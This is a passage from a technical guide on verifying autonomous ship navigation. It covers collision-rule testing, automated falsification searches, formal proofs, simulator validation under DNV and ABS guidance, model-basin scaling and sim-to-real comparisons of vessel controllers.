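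Larsen and colleagues then simulated three encounters: head-on, crossing from starboard and crossing from port. They ran each one 100 times, varying the angles by up to five degrees, and the program behaved correctly every time. They warned that there was "no guarantee" that it would do so in more complex scenarios. Even for these three encounters, 100 successes in 100 runs are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 3%, and the simulation had no wind, waves or current.

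They then tested the program in simulated traffic from the Trondheim Fjord in Norway. The program navigated through the traffic, but they did not expect it to comply with COLREG every time, because the rules do not clearly define the right behaviour in many of these situations.

Later researchers have removed some of these limits. Waltz and Okhrin's software passed all 22 Imazu encounters, 18 of which have more than one target, though still on a calm sea. Krasowski and Althoff restricted their program to actions that a separate check had found to comply with the formal rules, and it never broke those rules or collided in their tests. This result is stronger than a high pass rate because it comes with a proof, but the proof assumes two vessels, open water and perfect knowledge of the other ship's position. It also does not cover last-minute emergency manoeuvres, for which COLREG gives no precise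 standard.

The most recent work relaxes the assumption of perfect knowledge and adds weather. *Staying on Spec* (2026) monitors compliance with formal COLREG rules in real time while allowing for uncertainty. The simulator that Patil and colleagues developed with ABS has separate scales for rain, fog and sea state, and includes seabed depth for two American ports.

An approver still cannot rank these systems by their scores, because the systems were tested in different encounters, with different ships and different definitions of a pass. A fair comparison would need a common set of encounters, common thresholds and some scenarios that the developers had not seen in advance.

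## Automated search for scenarios in which the ship fails

Random sampling is a slow way to find rare failures. If the ship fails in one scenario out of 100,000, a tester who draws scenarios at random needs 100,000 runs on average to find one failure. At a minute per run, this takes one computer 69 days, and the tester has to start again after each correction to the software.

Random sampling also makes no use of earlier results. A ship passes the test whether it exceeds the required distance by 30 metres or by two miles, but a sensible tester would look for failures in scenarios similar to the one with the 30-metre margin. Falsification automates this by having a program search for a scenario in which the system breaks a stated requirement, using the results so far to choose what to simulate next.

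### From requirement to score

The search needs a number that measures how close each run came to failure. This robustness score is positive when the ship meets the requirement and negative when it doesn't, and its size is the margin by which the ship met or missed it. If own ship has to stay at least 1,800 metres from another vessel, a run with a closest distance of 1,940 metres scores +140, and one with a closest distance of 1,310 metres scores −490.

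Testers can score a whole temporal-logic formula in the same way. They take the lowest score during the run for "always", the highest score within the interval for "at some point", and the lower of the two scores for "and". But a rule may combine metres with degrees, and the larger numbers can then hide the smaller ones. Müller and colleagues therefore convert margins into time. At their simulated ship's maximum speed and rate of turn, 150 metres becomes 10 seconds and 10 degrees becomes about 12 seconds.

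The program also adds a large penalty to runs in which the rule never applies, to keep the search from settling on them. It therefore looks first for an encounter in which the rule applies, and then for a way to make the ship handle it badly.

### Gaussian-process search

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that estimates the score of every untested scenario and how uncertain each estimate is. Torben and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic*, use one to choose tests. The search goes like this:

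1. Simulate a few scenarios spread across the range and record their scores.
2. Fit the model to these scores.
3. Choose the next scenario where the estimated score is low or the uncertainty is high.
4. Simulate it, add the result and fit the model again.
5. Stop when a score is negative, or when the model rules out failure across the whole range at the desired level of confidence.

A common formula for the third step picks the scenario x with the lowest value of

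a(x) = μ(x) − 2σ(x)

where μ is the estimated score and σ its standard deviation. The model calculates them as

μ(x) = m + kᵀK⁻¹(y − m) and σ²(x) = s² − kᵀK⁻¹k

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation that the testers assume before any test, and y holds the scores so far. K holds the covariances between the tested scenarios, and k holds those between x and each tested scenario.

Suppose the testers vary only the speed of a crossing target, in whole knots from 6 to 18. They assume that the scores have a mean of 500 metres and a standard deviation of 400 metres, and that the scores at two speeds D knots apart have a correlation of exp(−D²/18). This gives 0.80 for speeds two knots apart and 0.14 for speeds six knots apart. The first three runs score +700 metres at 6 knots, +200 at 12 and +600 at 18. The table shows the model's results for four of the untested speeds.

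| Target speed | Estimate μ | Uncertainty σ | μ − 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 knots | 323 | 204 | −85 |
| 13 knots | 219 | 118 | −16 |
| 14 knots | 285 | 204 | −123 |
| 16 knots | 474 | 206 | +63 |

The search picks 14 knots for the fourth run. The estimate for 13 knots is lower, but the model's uncertainty is smaller there because 13 is so close to the test at 12. If the run at 14 knots scores −40, the testers have found a failure. If it scores +300, μ − 2σ rises above zero at every speed, and the search ends without finding a failure.

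Torben and colleagues tried their method on the collision-avoidance system of a small high-speed vessel, which was required to keep a safe distance, complete its mission and follow COLREG. The method covered the range of scenarios in a feasible time and found failures that would have been hard to find by hand or by brute force.

### Adaptive stress testing

A Gaussian process works best when a few numbers describe the whole scenario, and less well when the other ships can change course several times during a run, because each change adds parameters. In adaptive stress testing, a second program called the adversary makes these changes as the run unfolds. Reinforcement learning trains the adversary by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. An early and prominent use of the method was to test a prototype system for preventing mid-air collisions.

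*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* gives the general form of the reward:

- If the run ends in a failure, the adversary receives zero or a bonus.
- If the run ends without one, it receives −d, where d measures how far the run was from a failure.
- At every other step it receives log p, where p is the probability of the change it has just made.

The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, so the adversary gets the highest reward by finding the most likely failure. Suppose a target ship can cause a collision either with one violent turn, which has a probability of 0.001, or with three mild turns, which have a probability of 0.2 each. The violent turn reduces the reward by 6.9 points and the three mild turns reduce it by 4.8 in total, so the adversary should learn to make the mild turns. The probabilities have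 to come from traffic data or expert judgement, and if they are wrong, the failure the adversary finds may not be the most likely one.

### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method gradually shifts random sampling towards failures. Testers might start by drawing 200 target speeds from a bell curve centred on 12 knots with a standard deviation of 3. They simulate them all and keep the 20 with the lowest scores. If those 20 average 14.2 knots with a standard deviation of 0.8, the next 200 speeds come from a bell curve with that mean and standard deviation. If the search has found a failure, most of the samples are close to it after a few rounds.

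A search that uses a single bell curve can narrow to one kind of failure and miss another at the far end of the range. Müller and colleagues mention a 2022 study by He and colleagues that applied the method to ship collision avoidance using a mixture of bell curves, which can track several groups of failures at once.

The method can also help estimate how often failures would occur in service. If the search draws a failing scenario 50 times as often as it would come up in real traffic, testers count each such failure as one fiftieth of a failure. This correction needs a good description of real traffic.

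### A search against a system with a known flaw

The co-simulation study, by researchers from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, SINTEF and DNV, applies adaptive stress testing to a collision-avoidance system treated as a black box. Co-simulation links separate models of parts such as the hull, machinery, rudder and autopilot without requiring suppliers to reveal their code. The adversary received the positions and speeds of the ships and the rudder and throttle commands of the ship under test, but not the internal state of the software. This arrangement would suit a classification society that has to assess a product without seeing its source code.

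Each simulation involved own ship and two target ships. Own ship's software calculated a risk score for each target and reacted only to the riskier one, always with half throttle and a fixed turn to starboard. The researchers knew that this design was vulnerable when both targets were dangerous at once, so the experiment tested whether the search could exploit a known flaw.

DNV's scenario generator supplied 100 starting situations. After 250 seconds, the adversary could begin to redirect the target ships, giving each up to five new waypoints. It could change the direction of a leg by at most 30 degrees at a time, and a ship's new waypoints had to lead towards that ship's destination. The reward was higher for smooth tracks and for courses that would intercept own ship. Training took ten million steps, or about five days on 64 processor cores.

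The trained adversary caused a collision with own ship in 68 of the 100 situations, and the average over five separate training runs was 66.8%. This version had a memory of earlier observations, meant to make up for the hidden information. A version without memory averaged 65.2% and had the best single run, at 71%, so the evidence that memory helped is weak.

It is also hard to tell how much the guided search helped. The researchers scored the adversary on the same 100 situations they had trained it on, and did not compare it with random waypoints. Since the target ships had no collision avoidance and own ship could react to only one of them, random waypoints might have caused quite a few collisions too.

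When the researchers changed the software to turn to port instead of starboard, the same adversary caused collisions in only 19% of the situations. After another ten million steps of training against both versions, it caused collisions in 55% of situations with either one. Most of the apparent improvement had come from testing the new version with an adversary that had learned to exploit the old one. After a software update, testers should therefore run a new search as well as repeat the scenarios found by the last one.

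### Training on the failures

Developers can also use a search to improve the software. Müller and colleagues built one into the training of a navigation program. In each round, the search took 16 new starting situations and tried up to 320 times in each to find behaviour by the other vessel that led the current program to break a rule. The resulting scenarios replaced the oldest in a pool of 1,024, and the program practised on scenarios drawn at random from the pool.

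The researchers tried three search algorithms and trained ten programs with each. The choice of algorithm made little difference. All three raised compliance on random encounters to about 90%. On the difficult encounters, compliance was at least 71.7%, about twice that of the baseline programs, which were trained without the search. The programs trained with the search made larger evasive turns but reached their destinations less often.

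The difficult encounters came from the pools on which these programs had trained, so the comparison probably overstates their advantage. The programs still broke the rule in more than a quarter of them. Once a developer has trained on a set of failures, good results on that set are weak evidence of safety. An approver should ask for a new search against the final version, preferably with a different algorithm, and the developer should keep the resulting scenarios out of training.

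### When the search finds nothing

A failure the search finds is certain within the simulator, because anyone with the same software and settings can replay it. Whether it would also happen at sea depends on how closely the simulator matches the ship.

A search that finds no failure is harder to interpret. In the example with the crossing target, four good scores were enough to clear all 13 speeds because the testers had assumed that scores change slowly with speed. If they had assumed that the correlation between scores falls to 0.14 at a speed difference of two knots rather than six, the same four scores would leave μ − 2σ at about −300 metres for a target at 9 knots, and the search would have to continue. The confidence level therefore depends on how smoothly scores are assumed to vary with speed, as well as on the tests.

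Scores often change abruptly between similar scenarios because navigation software switches behaviour at thresholds. If it classifies a vessel as head-on at 4.9 degrees from the bow and as crossing at 5.1, it may turn in one case and hold its course in the other. A model that assumes scores change smoothly can miss a narrow band of failures beside such a threshold. Testers can reduce this risk by searching separately on each side of known thresholds. They can also hold back some simulated scenarios and check whether the scores fall within the model's predicted ranges as often as they should.

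Adaptive stress testing and the cross-entropy method provide even less reassurance when they find no failures. They usually stop when the testers run out of time, and they do not calculate how much of the range is unexplored. In one situation in the co-simulation study, own ship was much faster than both targets, and two of the three learning algorithms found no collision. The third found one by sending a target off at a wide angle and then turning it sharply. In two other situations, none of the algorithms found a collision because the targets could not reach own ship, so those results cannot be used to judge the software.

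### Formal proof and its assumptions

Foster, Gleirscher and Calinescu (2020), in *Towards Deductive Verification of Control Algorithms for Autonomous Marine Vehicles*, argue that simulation can mostly only reveal defects, because it covers a small fraction of the possible inputs. A proof can cover all of them. Such a proof usually relies on an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true whatever the controller does and however the vessel then moves. To prove that a vessel stays within a speed limit, for example, engineers would show that the controller never accelerates it when it is already at the limit.

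Foster and colleagues used a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof, on a model of a small survey vessel. They treated the vessel as a single point with mass, left out crosswind and water resistance, and considered only stationary obstacles. They did not specify how the controller's collision-avoidance mode behaves, so the proof could not cover the avoidance manoeuvre. They presented this as work in progress, but it shows how much engineers may have to simplify a ship before they can prove something about it.

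Krasowski and Althoff's program covers moving traffic. It can choose only manoeuvres that comply with the formal rules, and it detects an imminent collision by calculating every position the other vessel could reach within fixed limits on its speed and acceleration. The guarantee holds only if the other vessel stays within those limits and own ship responds exactly as its model predicts, and that model has no wind or waves. The run must also begin before any of the collision rules apply, but they may already apply when a small boat first appears on radar at half a mile.

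A search can use a detailed simulator with waves and sensor errors but tries only some of the scenarios, while a proof covers every scenario in a simplified model of the world. *Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design* (Glomsrud et al., 2024) combines formal evidence with simulation. In contract-based design, engineers write down what each part of the system guarantees and what it assumes about the others. For instance, the planner might guarantee a safe distance as long as the tracker's position error stays below 50 metres. Engineers can then search in simulation for cases where the error exceeds that limit.

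Physical tests can also challenge a proof's assumptions. *Digital-physical testbed for ship autonomy studies in the Marine Cybernetics Laboratory basin* (2025) describes an experiment in which a docking controller with safety guarantees steered a scale-model vessel.

### Do contrived collisions count against a ship?

A developer may object, sometimes fairly, that no real captain would behave like the adversary. In earlier work on stress testing, the adversary controlled a target ship's acceleration directly and could make it follow a jerky track, repeatedly steering towards own ship. Waypoints make the tracks smoother, but the targets in the co-simulation study were still rewarded for heading towards own ship and never gave way. The study's 68% measures how well the adversary worked and should not be read as an accident rate.

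Müller and colleagues restrict the other vessel to lawful behaviour, but this only partly answers the objection, because real ships sometimes break the rules. Scenarios can also be based on recorded traffic, but according to *From Vessel Trajectories to Safety-Critical Encounter Scenarios* (2026), there are still few systematic ways to generate many varied and dangerous encounters while preserving the characteristics of real traffic.

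An approver can learn more by investigating each failure than by arguing about whether the whole set is realistic. Testers could make the target ship's turns gentler until the collision disappears, which would show how unusual its behaviour has to be to cause one. They could also give experienced navigators the same encounter in a simulator. If the navigators collide too, the encounter may have no good solution and should count less against the ship being tested.

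The cause of a failure matters more than the exact track that revealed it. If a strange scenario shows that the software reacts to only one ship at a time, the software could also fail in an ordinary crossing with two vessels that follow the rules. Such a flaw is a good reason to withhold approval until the developer has corrected it.

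## Simulators and model basins: how far their results carry over

Most encounter tests and automated searches run in simulation, so their results depend on how accurately the simulator models the ship, sea and sensors. According to *Towards simulation-based verification of autonomous navigation systems*, real-life testing alone cannot make autonomous navigation safe enough to deploy, and developers will also need large-scale, systematic simulation. An approver has to judge which results from a simulator or a model ship still hold for a full-size ship at sea.

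This is easier to follow with a simpler function than collision avoidance. When the 90-metre container ship from the earlier examples enters its fallback state, it stops in a waiting area, and a controller holds it there with thrusters. Several times a second, the controller compares the ship's position and heading with the desired ones and orders a thrust:

thrust = P·e + I·∫e dt + D·de/dt

Here e is the error, and P, I and D are gains that the developer tunes. The first term pushes harder as the ship drifts further. The second builds up over time to counter a steady wind or current. The third slows the ship as it returns so that it does not overshoot. Engineers call this a PID controller, after its proportional, integral and derivative terms.

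### One controller at four stages

| Stage | What is real | What is simulated or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop simulation | The control algorithm | Ship, sea, sensors, thrusters and control computer |
| Hardware-in-the-loop test | The final software on the ship's own computer, with real timing and connections | Ship, sea, sensors and thrusters |
| Scale model in a basin | Water, hull shape and small propellers | Full-size friction and engines, the ship's own computer and its usual sensors |
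| Full-size vessel | The whole ship in the weather of the day | Any condition that does not occur during the trial |

In a desktop simulation, a program calculates the forces on the ship, works out its position a fraction of a second later and passes that position to the controller. *Digital-physical testbed for ship autonomy studies in the Marine Cybernetics Laboratory basin* describes several such simulators at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). The fastest models every vessel as a rectangular block and leaves out the time that thrusters take to respond. A more detailed one calculates wave loads from the shape of the hull, but leaves out friction and strongly nonlinear effects.

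The quick simulator is good for finding basic errors, such as a controller that pushes the ship away from its target. It can also make a badly tuned controller look stable, because it leaves out thruster delay. A real thruster that responds two seconds late may still be pushing when the ship is already back in place.

The next stage is hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which the control computer that will go on board steers a simulated ship. According to DNV's *HIL testing*, testers treat the control system as a black box.

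Simulation is most useful for testing faults. For example, testers can freeze the satellite position at its last value while a simulated wind pushes a container ship sideways. The controller receives an error of zero and orders no extra thrust, so the ship drifts until some other part of the system detects that the position is wrong. Testers can measure how long detection takes and how far the ship drifts. They can then repeat the test with the fault at a different moment, which would be slow and risky on a real ship.

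DNV's *HIL Testing for Offshore Systems* reports that its specialists have tested more than 500 control systems this way since 2002 and found more than 14,000 issues, about 28 per system. DNV sells this service, and the total does not show how serious the issues were. The result is still good evidence that software often reaches this stage with faults that earlier tests missed.

A model basin uses real water instead of simulated water, but it is less realistic than a simulator in other ways. NTNU's model vessels run their software on a Raspberry Pi, a small, inexpensive computer, so a basin test does not check the timing and connections of the computer that will control the ship. Developers therefore need both simulator and basin tests.

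After basin tests, NTNU's researchers can move to *milliAmpere1*, a prototype passenger ferry, and then to the research ship *Gunnerus*. On a full-size vessel, the engines, sensors and sea are all real, but testers can no longer set the wave conditions.

### Deciding whether a simulator is good enough

Eisinger, Rostock and colleagues (2025), in *Modularized simulation to manage complex systems throughout the lifetime*, distinguish false negatives, where a simulation leads engineers to reject a design that would have worked, from false positives, where it leads them to accept one that will fail. False negatives waste money, while the flaw behind a false positive may come to light in a field trial, when changes are expensive, or remain hidden until it causes an accident.

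Eisinger and colleagues, who work for DNV, argue that nobody can estimate how likely a simulation model is to fail. DNV's recommended practice for models based on physical equations, *Assurance of simulation models* (2021), therefore starts from the risk of using the model for a particular purpose. As DNV's *Accuracy and assurance in co-simulations* explains, assessors judge how uncertain it is that the model represents reality from factors such as its complexity, the novelty of the design and the accuracy of the input data. They combine this uncertainty with the severity of the consequences to determine how much confidence the model needs.

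With low uncertainty, the required level ranges from 0 for minor consequences to 3 for catastrophic ones. High uncertainty raises it by two levels, but if the consequences are catastrophic, the model is "not trusted". The container ship's simulator might need level 2 for holding position in a sheltered bay, while DNV might not trust it for four-metre waves beside a reef.

ABS's *Guidance Notes on Verification and Validation of Models, Simulations, and Digital Twins* (2024) also start from the intended use, but give more weight to the other evidence available. ABS suggests scoring a simulator's influence on a decision as

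influence = 2R + 2 − S

R is 0 if the results only inform people, 1 if they lead to a recommendation that a person considers, and 2 if software acts on them directly. S is 0 if there is no other evidence, 1 if there is limited data from a similar system or a second credible simulation, and 2 if there is ample data as well as a second simulation. A score of 4 or more means high influence, 2 or 3 means moderate influence, and anything lower means low influence.

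Suppose an approver relies on a recommendation from the simulator to decide whether the ship can safely hold position, so R is 1. The influence is 4 with no other evidence and 2 with the best supporting evidence. If a wrong decision could immediately endanger people, ABS's sample matrix rates the use of the simulator as highly critical at both levels of influence. The developer therefore still needs to check the simulator thoroughly, even when there is strong evidence from elsewhere.

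ABS divides this checking into three parts:

1. Conceptual validation assesses whether the assumptions suit the purpose. Ignoring the response time of the thrusters may be reasonable for planning a voyage but not for holding position.
2. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly and that its stored data match the real ship.
3. Results validation compares the simulator's output with measurements.

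Testers can validate a simulator's results by predicting what the ship will do and then measuring it, or by setting aside some existing measurements and checking whether the simulator reproduces them. Neither is possible for conditions in which nobody has observed the ship, and the methods ABS lists for those conditions are mostly weaker. They include asking experts whether the results look reasonable, checking that the results remain plausible in extreme conditions, and comparing them with benchmarks. If the ship has sailed only in two-metre waves, the evidence for its simulated behaviour in four-metre waves is mainly of this weaker kind.

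ABS recommends validating a simulator over its full range of intended use where possible, and warns that using it outside the validated range adds uncertainty. It describes simulation results as "not a substitute for testing", which agrees with the MASS Code.

The uncertainty in a simulator's prediction can change the conclusion. Suppose the waiting area allows the container ship to drift up to 20 metres, and the simulator predicts a maximum of 15. If earlier comparisons with measurements showed errors of up to three metres, the ship still has two metres to spare. If the errors reached eight metres, the ship could drift as far as 23 metres, so the same prediction does not show that it will stay inside the area.

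ABS leaves it to simulator developers and users to set limits on such errors. If the results fail to meet the criteria, ABS allows them to gather different evidence, restrict how they use the simulator or revise the criteria. Revising the criteria has the same weakness as an approval basis that can change after a failed test.

### A drillship model in NTNU's basin

NTNU's tank is 32 metres long, 6.4 metres wide and up to 1.5 metres deep. A single hinged flap at one end makes the waves, and a sloping beach at the other absorbs them. Infrared cameras along the tank track reflective markers on the model and send its position and heading to the controller.

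To check the more detailed simulator, the NTNU researchers attached four mooring lines to a 2.444-metre, 1:90 scale model of a drillship. They ran 44 tests in irregular waves, with significant wave heights from 0.5 to 5.5 centimetres and peak periods from 0.71 to 1.61 seconds. In each test, they compared the average wave load on the mooring lines with the load from a simulation of the same waves.

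The mean absolute error was 0.038 newtons for the force along the ship, 0.029 newtons for the force across it, and 0.018 newton-metres for the turning moment. The root-mean-square errors, which give more weight to large errors, were 0.059 newtons, 0.049 newtons and 0.029 newton-metres. These are more than 50% higher than the mean absolute errors, which suggests that a few tests had much larger errors than the rest. The simulation followed the trend from one sea state to the next, most clearly for the two forces, but systematically overpredicted the loads.

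The researchers attribute this error to differences between the simulated ship and the model in the tank. The simulated ship was 2.58 metres long and had a significantly greater draught and mass than the model. It also had a drilling turret, which the laboratory had sealed off on the model. These are errors in the stored data, so the second of ABS's checks should catch them before wave testing starts. The researchers are still updating the simulation, so it is unclear how much of the error comes from these differences and how much from the wave calculations.

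Overpredicting loads errs on the side of safety, because a designer would then specify stronger thrusters than necessary, but the same simulator could underpredict the loads on another hull. The researchers limit its use to relative trends and early design work, and do not claim absolute accuracy for other vessels or loading conditions. The wave maker is listed as producing waves of acceptable quality only up to a period of 1.5 seconds, so the longest waves in the tests were slightly outside its normal range.

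For tests of a free-running vessel, the researchers used a different model, the 0.99-metre *C/S Voyager*, in calm water. It had to move to the four corners of a three-metre square, with a different heading at each. They ran the same control software in a simplified simulation and in the tank.

The vessel completed the task in both simulation and the tank, but less accurately in the tank. The root-mean-square position error was 0.062 metres in simulation and 0.180 metres, or 18% of the vessel's length, in the tank. The heading error rose almost tenfold, from 0.44 to 4.3 degrees, while the speed error hardly changed, from 0.031 to 0.036 metres per second. Comparing only the speeds would therefore have overstated the simulator's accuracy.

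The researchers attribute most of the difference to thruster behaviour and disturbances that the simplified simulation left out. They consider the error acceptable at this stage because the test was meant to show that the algorithm works on a physical vessel. This is reasonable, but validating the container ship's fallback state requires more evidence. The mooring tests measured wave loads on a ship held by lines, and the corner tests measured a controller's performance in calm water, so neither shows how well a controller holds a free-floating ship in waves.

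### Scaling the results to a full-size ship

Gravity and inertia largely determine how a ship moves in waves. Their relative importance depends on the Froude number,

Fr = U / √(gL)

where U is speed, L is length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If a ship is λ times as long as its model, the two have the same Froude number when

U(ship) / U(model) = √λ

Speed scales by √λ, so time, which is length divided by speed, scales by λ/√λ, or √λ. At 1:90, lengths increase 90 times, and speeds and times about 9.5 times. Accelerations stay the same, because λ divided by (√λ)² is 1. Mass increases with volume, so forces increase by λ³, or 729,000 times at this scale, if the water has the same density.

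| Quantity | Multiply by | Drillship model | Full-size equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the ship | 90 | 2.444 m | 220 m |
| Highest significant wave height | 90 | 5.5 cm | about 5 m |
| Longest peak period | 9.5 | 1.61 s | about 15 s |
| Mean error in force along the ship | 729,000 | 0.038 N | about 28,000 N |

The basin can therefore produce the equivalent of a severe storm without endangering anyone. Even an error of 0.038 newtons on the model corresponds to roughly the weight of 2.8 tonnes on the full-size ship.

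Friction follows a different rule. It depends on the Reynolds number,

Re = UL / ν

where ν is the viscosity of the water divided by its density. With the speed that Froude scaling requires, the ship's Reynolds number is λ√λ times the model's, or about 850 times at 1:90. To match it in ordinary water, the model would have to travel 90 times faster than the ship instead of 9.5 times slower. For a ship at 12 knots, this is about 560 metres per second, faster than sound travels in air.

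Testers therefore scale the waves correctly and accept that friction is relatively stronger on the model than on the ship, which may damp a slow drift too much. Water also flows differently around small propeller blades, which changes the thrust they produce. The NTNU researchers expect the controller's design and most of its software to carry over to a larger vessel, but not its gains, so engineers have to measure the larger vessel's behaviour and tune the controller again.

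Timing also changes with scale. A delay of 0.1 seconds in the model's electronics has the same effect as a delay of almost one second on a ship 90 times as long, so software that works on the ship can be too slow for the model. Time limits must also be scaled for the test to be correct. A 60-second timer, like the one in the lost-link example, would have to run for only 6.3 seconds on the model.

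Engines are also difficult to scale down. *Hardware in the Loop Emulation of Ship Propulsion Systems at Model Scale* points out that model ships have much simpler propulsion systems than real ships, and that these systems respond quite differently. It proposes hardware-in-the-loop testing in the basin, with a numerical simulation of the propulsion system coupled to the physical model. This should make the engine's response more realistic, but it does not correct the flow of water around the propeller.

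### What a basin usually leaves out

Basins differ. Some laboratories add wind and currents or even ice, while others work only in calm water. For an autonomous ship, the usual gaps are:

- Radar clutter. A model that gets its position from cameras has no need of radar, and the walls of a small tank would return echoes that no ship meets at sea.
- Satellite-position errors. The cameras measure position directly, so the controller never has to deal with a signal that jumps or disappears.
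- Waves from several directions. With one wave maker, testers can turn the model to face the waves at another angle, but they cannot send a swell from the west and wind waves from the south at the same time.
- Other traffic. Two nautical miles, the distance at which the container ship began to give way in an earlier example, is 41 metres at 1:90. NTNU's tank is shorter than that and much narrower.
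- Long duration. At the equivalent of 12 knots, a 1:90 model crosses the whole tank in 49 seconds, which represents less than eight minutes at sea.

Testers can fill some of these gaps artificially, for example by adding recorded satellite positioning errors to the positions measured by the cameras. Tests on open water can also combine real and simulated elements. *Sim2Sea* (2026) took navigation software trained in simulation and ran it on a 17-ton vessel. The coastline and fixed obstacles existed only on a virtual map, but the other vessels were real and the software detected them through AIS. This lets a real vessel approach a virtual reef without danger, but it cannot test whether radar or cameras would have detected a real one.

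### The same controller in simulation and at sea

Van der Saag, Trevisan and colleagues (2025), in *Active Disturbance Rejection Control for Trajectory Tracking of a Seagoing USV*, compared a 2.5-metre uncrewed boat's existing PID controller with one that needs no model of the boat. The second controller estimates the combined effect of waves, currents and the boat's own unknown behaviour, and sets thrust to cancel it. They tested both controllers in simulation, in the harbour of Scheveningen in the Netherlands, and about a kilometre offshore, without changing the settings.

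| | Simulation | Field trials |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in distance from the planned track, compared with PID | 30–40% | 10–20% |
| Energy use, compared with PID | About equal when there was a current | About 50% higher at sea |
| Roughest conditions | 2.5 m waves and a current of 0.5 m/s | Sea state 1–2 and a current of about 0.36 m/s |
| Runs per controller and condition | 5 | 2 |

The simulation correctly predicted which controller would follow the track better, but overestimated that controller's advantage by a factor of two or more. It also did not predict the extra energy use at sea, which would matter for a battery-powered ship that has to hold position until help arrives. Offshore, the new controller's estimate of the disturbance sometimes jumped sharply and drove its turning command to the limit, which never happened in simulation.

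The comparison is imperfect because safety constraints forced the researchers to use wider turns in the field, which they think probably reduced the new controller's advantage. The calmer weather is a less convincing explanation for the smaller advantage, since the new controller was also clearly better in simulation without waves or current.

The simulator's treatment of waves is a more serious problem. Van der Saag and colleagues checked the simulated boat's horizontal movements against a model based on measurements of the real boat, but could not check its rolling, pitching and heaving without expensive tests in a wave tank. In the simulation, even 2.5-metre waves had little effect on the boat's distance from its track, and the researchers suspect that the simulated waves push the boat too weakly. The simulator was therefore least reliable in rough seas, which are the conditions an approver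 would most want to simulate.

A larger experiment shows how much a small omission can matter. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier, 2026) reports 210 trials in simulation and 210 matching trials on a 1.35-metre catamaran for collecting floating waste. The vessel had to pass within 15 centimetres of a target. The researchers used simulated camera detections in both sets of trials, so that any difference would come from the control of the vessel. They also added disturbances such as a weakened thruster and an off-centre load.

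In normal conditions, the vessel reached every target in both simulation and the field, passing within an average of two centimetres in simulation and four in the field. Preliminary tests had shown that a chip on the vessel limited how quickly the thruster commands could change, which the original simulator did not model. When the researchers deliberately used a controller trained without this limit, the vessel swung from side to side in the field and reached only 11 of 15 targets. With the limit added, the test simulator reproduced the swinging well, but the simulated vessel still reached 14 of 15 targets.

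Batista and colleagues conclude that developers of similar vessels should first model the thrusters accurately and then the forces of the water. NTNU's corner test is consistent with this. The simulation model of the small ferry *milliAmpere* in *Trajectory Planning and Control for Automatic Docking of ASVs with Full-Scale Experiments* (2020) includes separate equations for how quickly the thrusters turn and the propellers change speed.

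Good results in a simulator also do not show that the simulator is accurate. *Sim-to-Real RL for ASVs using SysID* (2026) trained controllers in simulators with different settings and then tested them on a real vessel. The controller from a simulator fitted to a single zigzag manoeuvre did about as well in training as the others, but on the water it missed a turn and became unstable. Two other controllers had typical errors of 1.07 and 0.39 metres when holding position, so simulator settings alone changed the error by a factor of almost three.

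These were all small vessels, and waves that barely move a container ship can throw a two-metre boat around. The size of the differences may therefore not carry over to larger ships, but the causes probably do, since large ships also have thrusters that respond slowly and sail in waves that are hard to model.

### Fitting a simulator to a full-size ship

Measurements from the ship itself avoid the scaling problem. *System Parameter Exploration of Ship Maneuvering Model for Automatic Docking / Berthing* (2021) explains that the conventional method has no established correction for scale, so engineers have to adjust the model by hand for the full-size ship. It proposes using an algorithm to find the parameters that best reproduce the ship's recorded movements. The researchers tested this on a scale model and limited the data to the equivalent of about seven hours at full scale to keep the method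 practical.

The drawback is that errors can cancel out. If the algorithm overestimates both the rudder's force and the hull's resistance to turning, the simulated ship may follow the recorded track perfectly but depart from the real ship's track at another speed, where the two errors no longer balance. Checking the parts separately, as ABS recommends for simulators made up of several models, reduces this risk.

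Mathioudakis, Papandreou and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Real-World Validation of a Physics-Based Ship Motion Prediction Model* that published comparisons with full-size ships are still rare. Their simulated tracks for the *Suzaku*, an 83-metre container ship, closely matched those of its real voyages, which is encouraging for ships of about that size.

The *Suzaku* simulation includes only the added resistance from waves within 45 degrees of the bow, and assumes that waves neither push the ship sideways nor turn it. Models of this type can also be inaccurate at very low speeds. The simulation may be suitable for predicting a coastal passage, but to show that a similar ship can hold its position in waves from the side, its developers would have to add the waves' sideways force and turning moment, then validate the result at close to zero speed.

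## Waves, wind and weather

Waves, wind and current all push real ships sideways, but waves cannot do this to the simulated *Suzaku*. Bad weather also weakens radar echoes and blurs camera images. A ship that avoided traffic perfectly on a clear, calm day may therefore handle worse in a rough sea and have less information about the vessels around it.

### Fast wave motion and slow drift

A ship in waves swings from side to side of its course every few seconds while also drifting slowly off course. Bryne, Fossen and Johansen (2015), in *Design of Inertial Navigation Systems for Marine Craft with Adaptive Wave Filtering*, call the fast part wave-frequency motion and the slow part low-frequency motion. Suppose waves swing the bow three degrees each way every eight seconds, while the wind turns the ship by one degree a minute. The swings cancel out, but after ten minutes the wind has turned the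 ship ten degrees off course.

The controller should ignore the swings and correct the slow turn, so engineers put a wave filter between the sensors and the controller. The filter estimates the wave-frequency part of each measurement and passes on only the rest. Halvorsen, Øveraas and colleagues (2020), in *Wave motion compensation in dynamic positioning of small autonomous vessels*, explain that larger ships do this because many thrusters respond too slowly to counter individual waves. Trying would also burn fuel, wear out machinery and, on some diesel-electric ships, risk a blackout. On their simulated 24-metre vessel, the thrusters take three seconds to build up thrust. In waves with a period of 6.5 seconds, that is almost half a cycle, so the thrust could easily push with the wave instead of against it.

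Small vessels are a partial exception because waves move them more. Halvorsen and colleagues therefore study how to counter wave motion during short, critical operations, such as recovering an underwater robot, when wear matters less.

The control system needs to respond to the slow part of the ship's motion in waves because its effects add up. Waves rock the hull and also exert a small average push on it. This drift force grows with the square of the wave height, so four-metre waves push about four times as hard as two-metre waves of the same length.

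A wave filter also has to be tuned to how often the ship meets the waves, which depends on its speed and direction. In deep water, this encounter frequency is

ω(encounter) = ω − ω²·U·cos β / g

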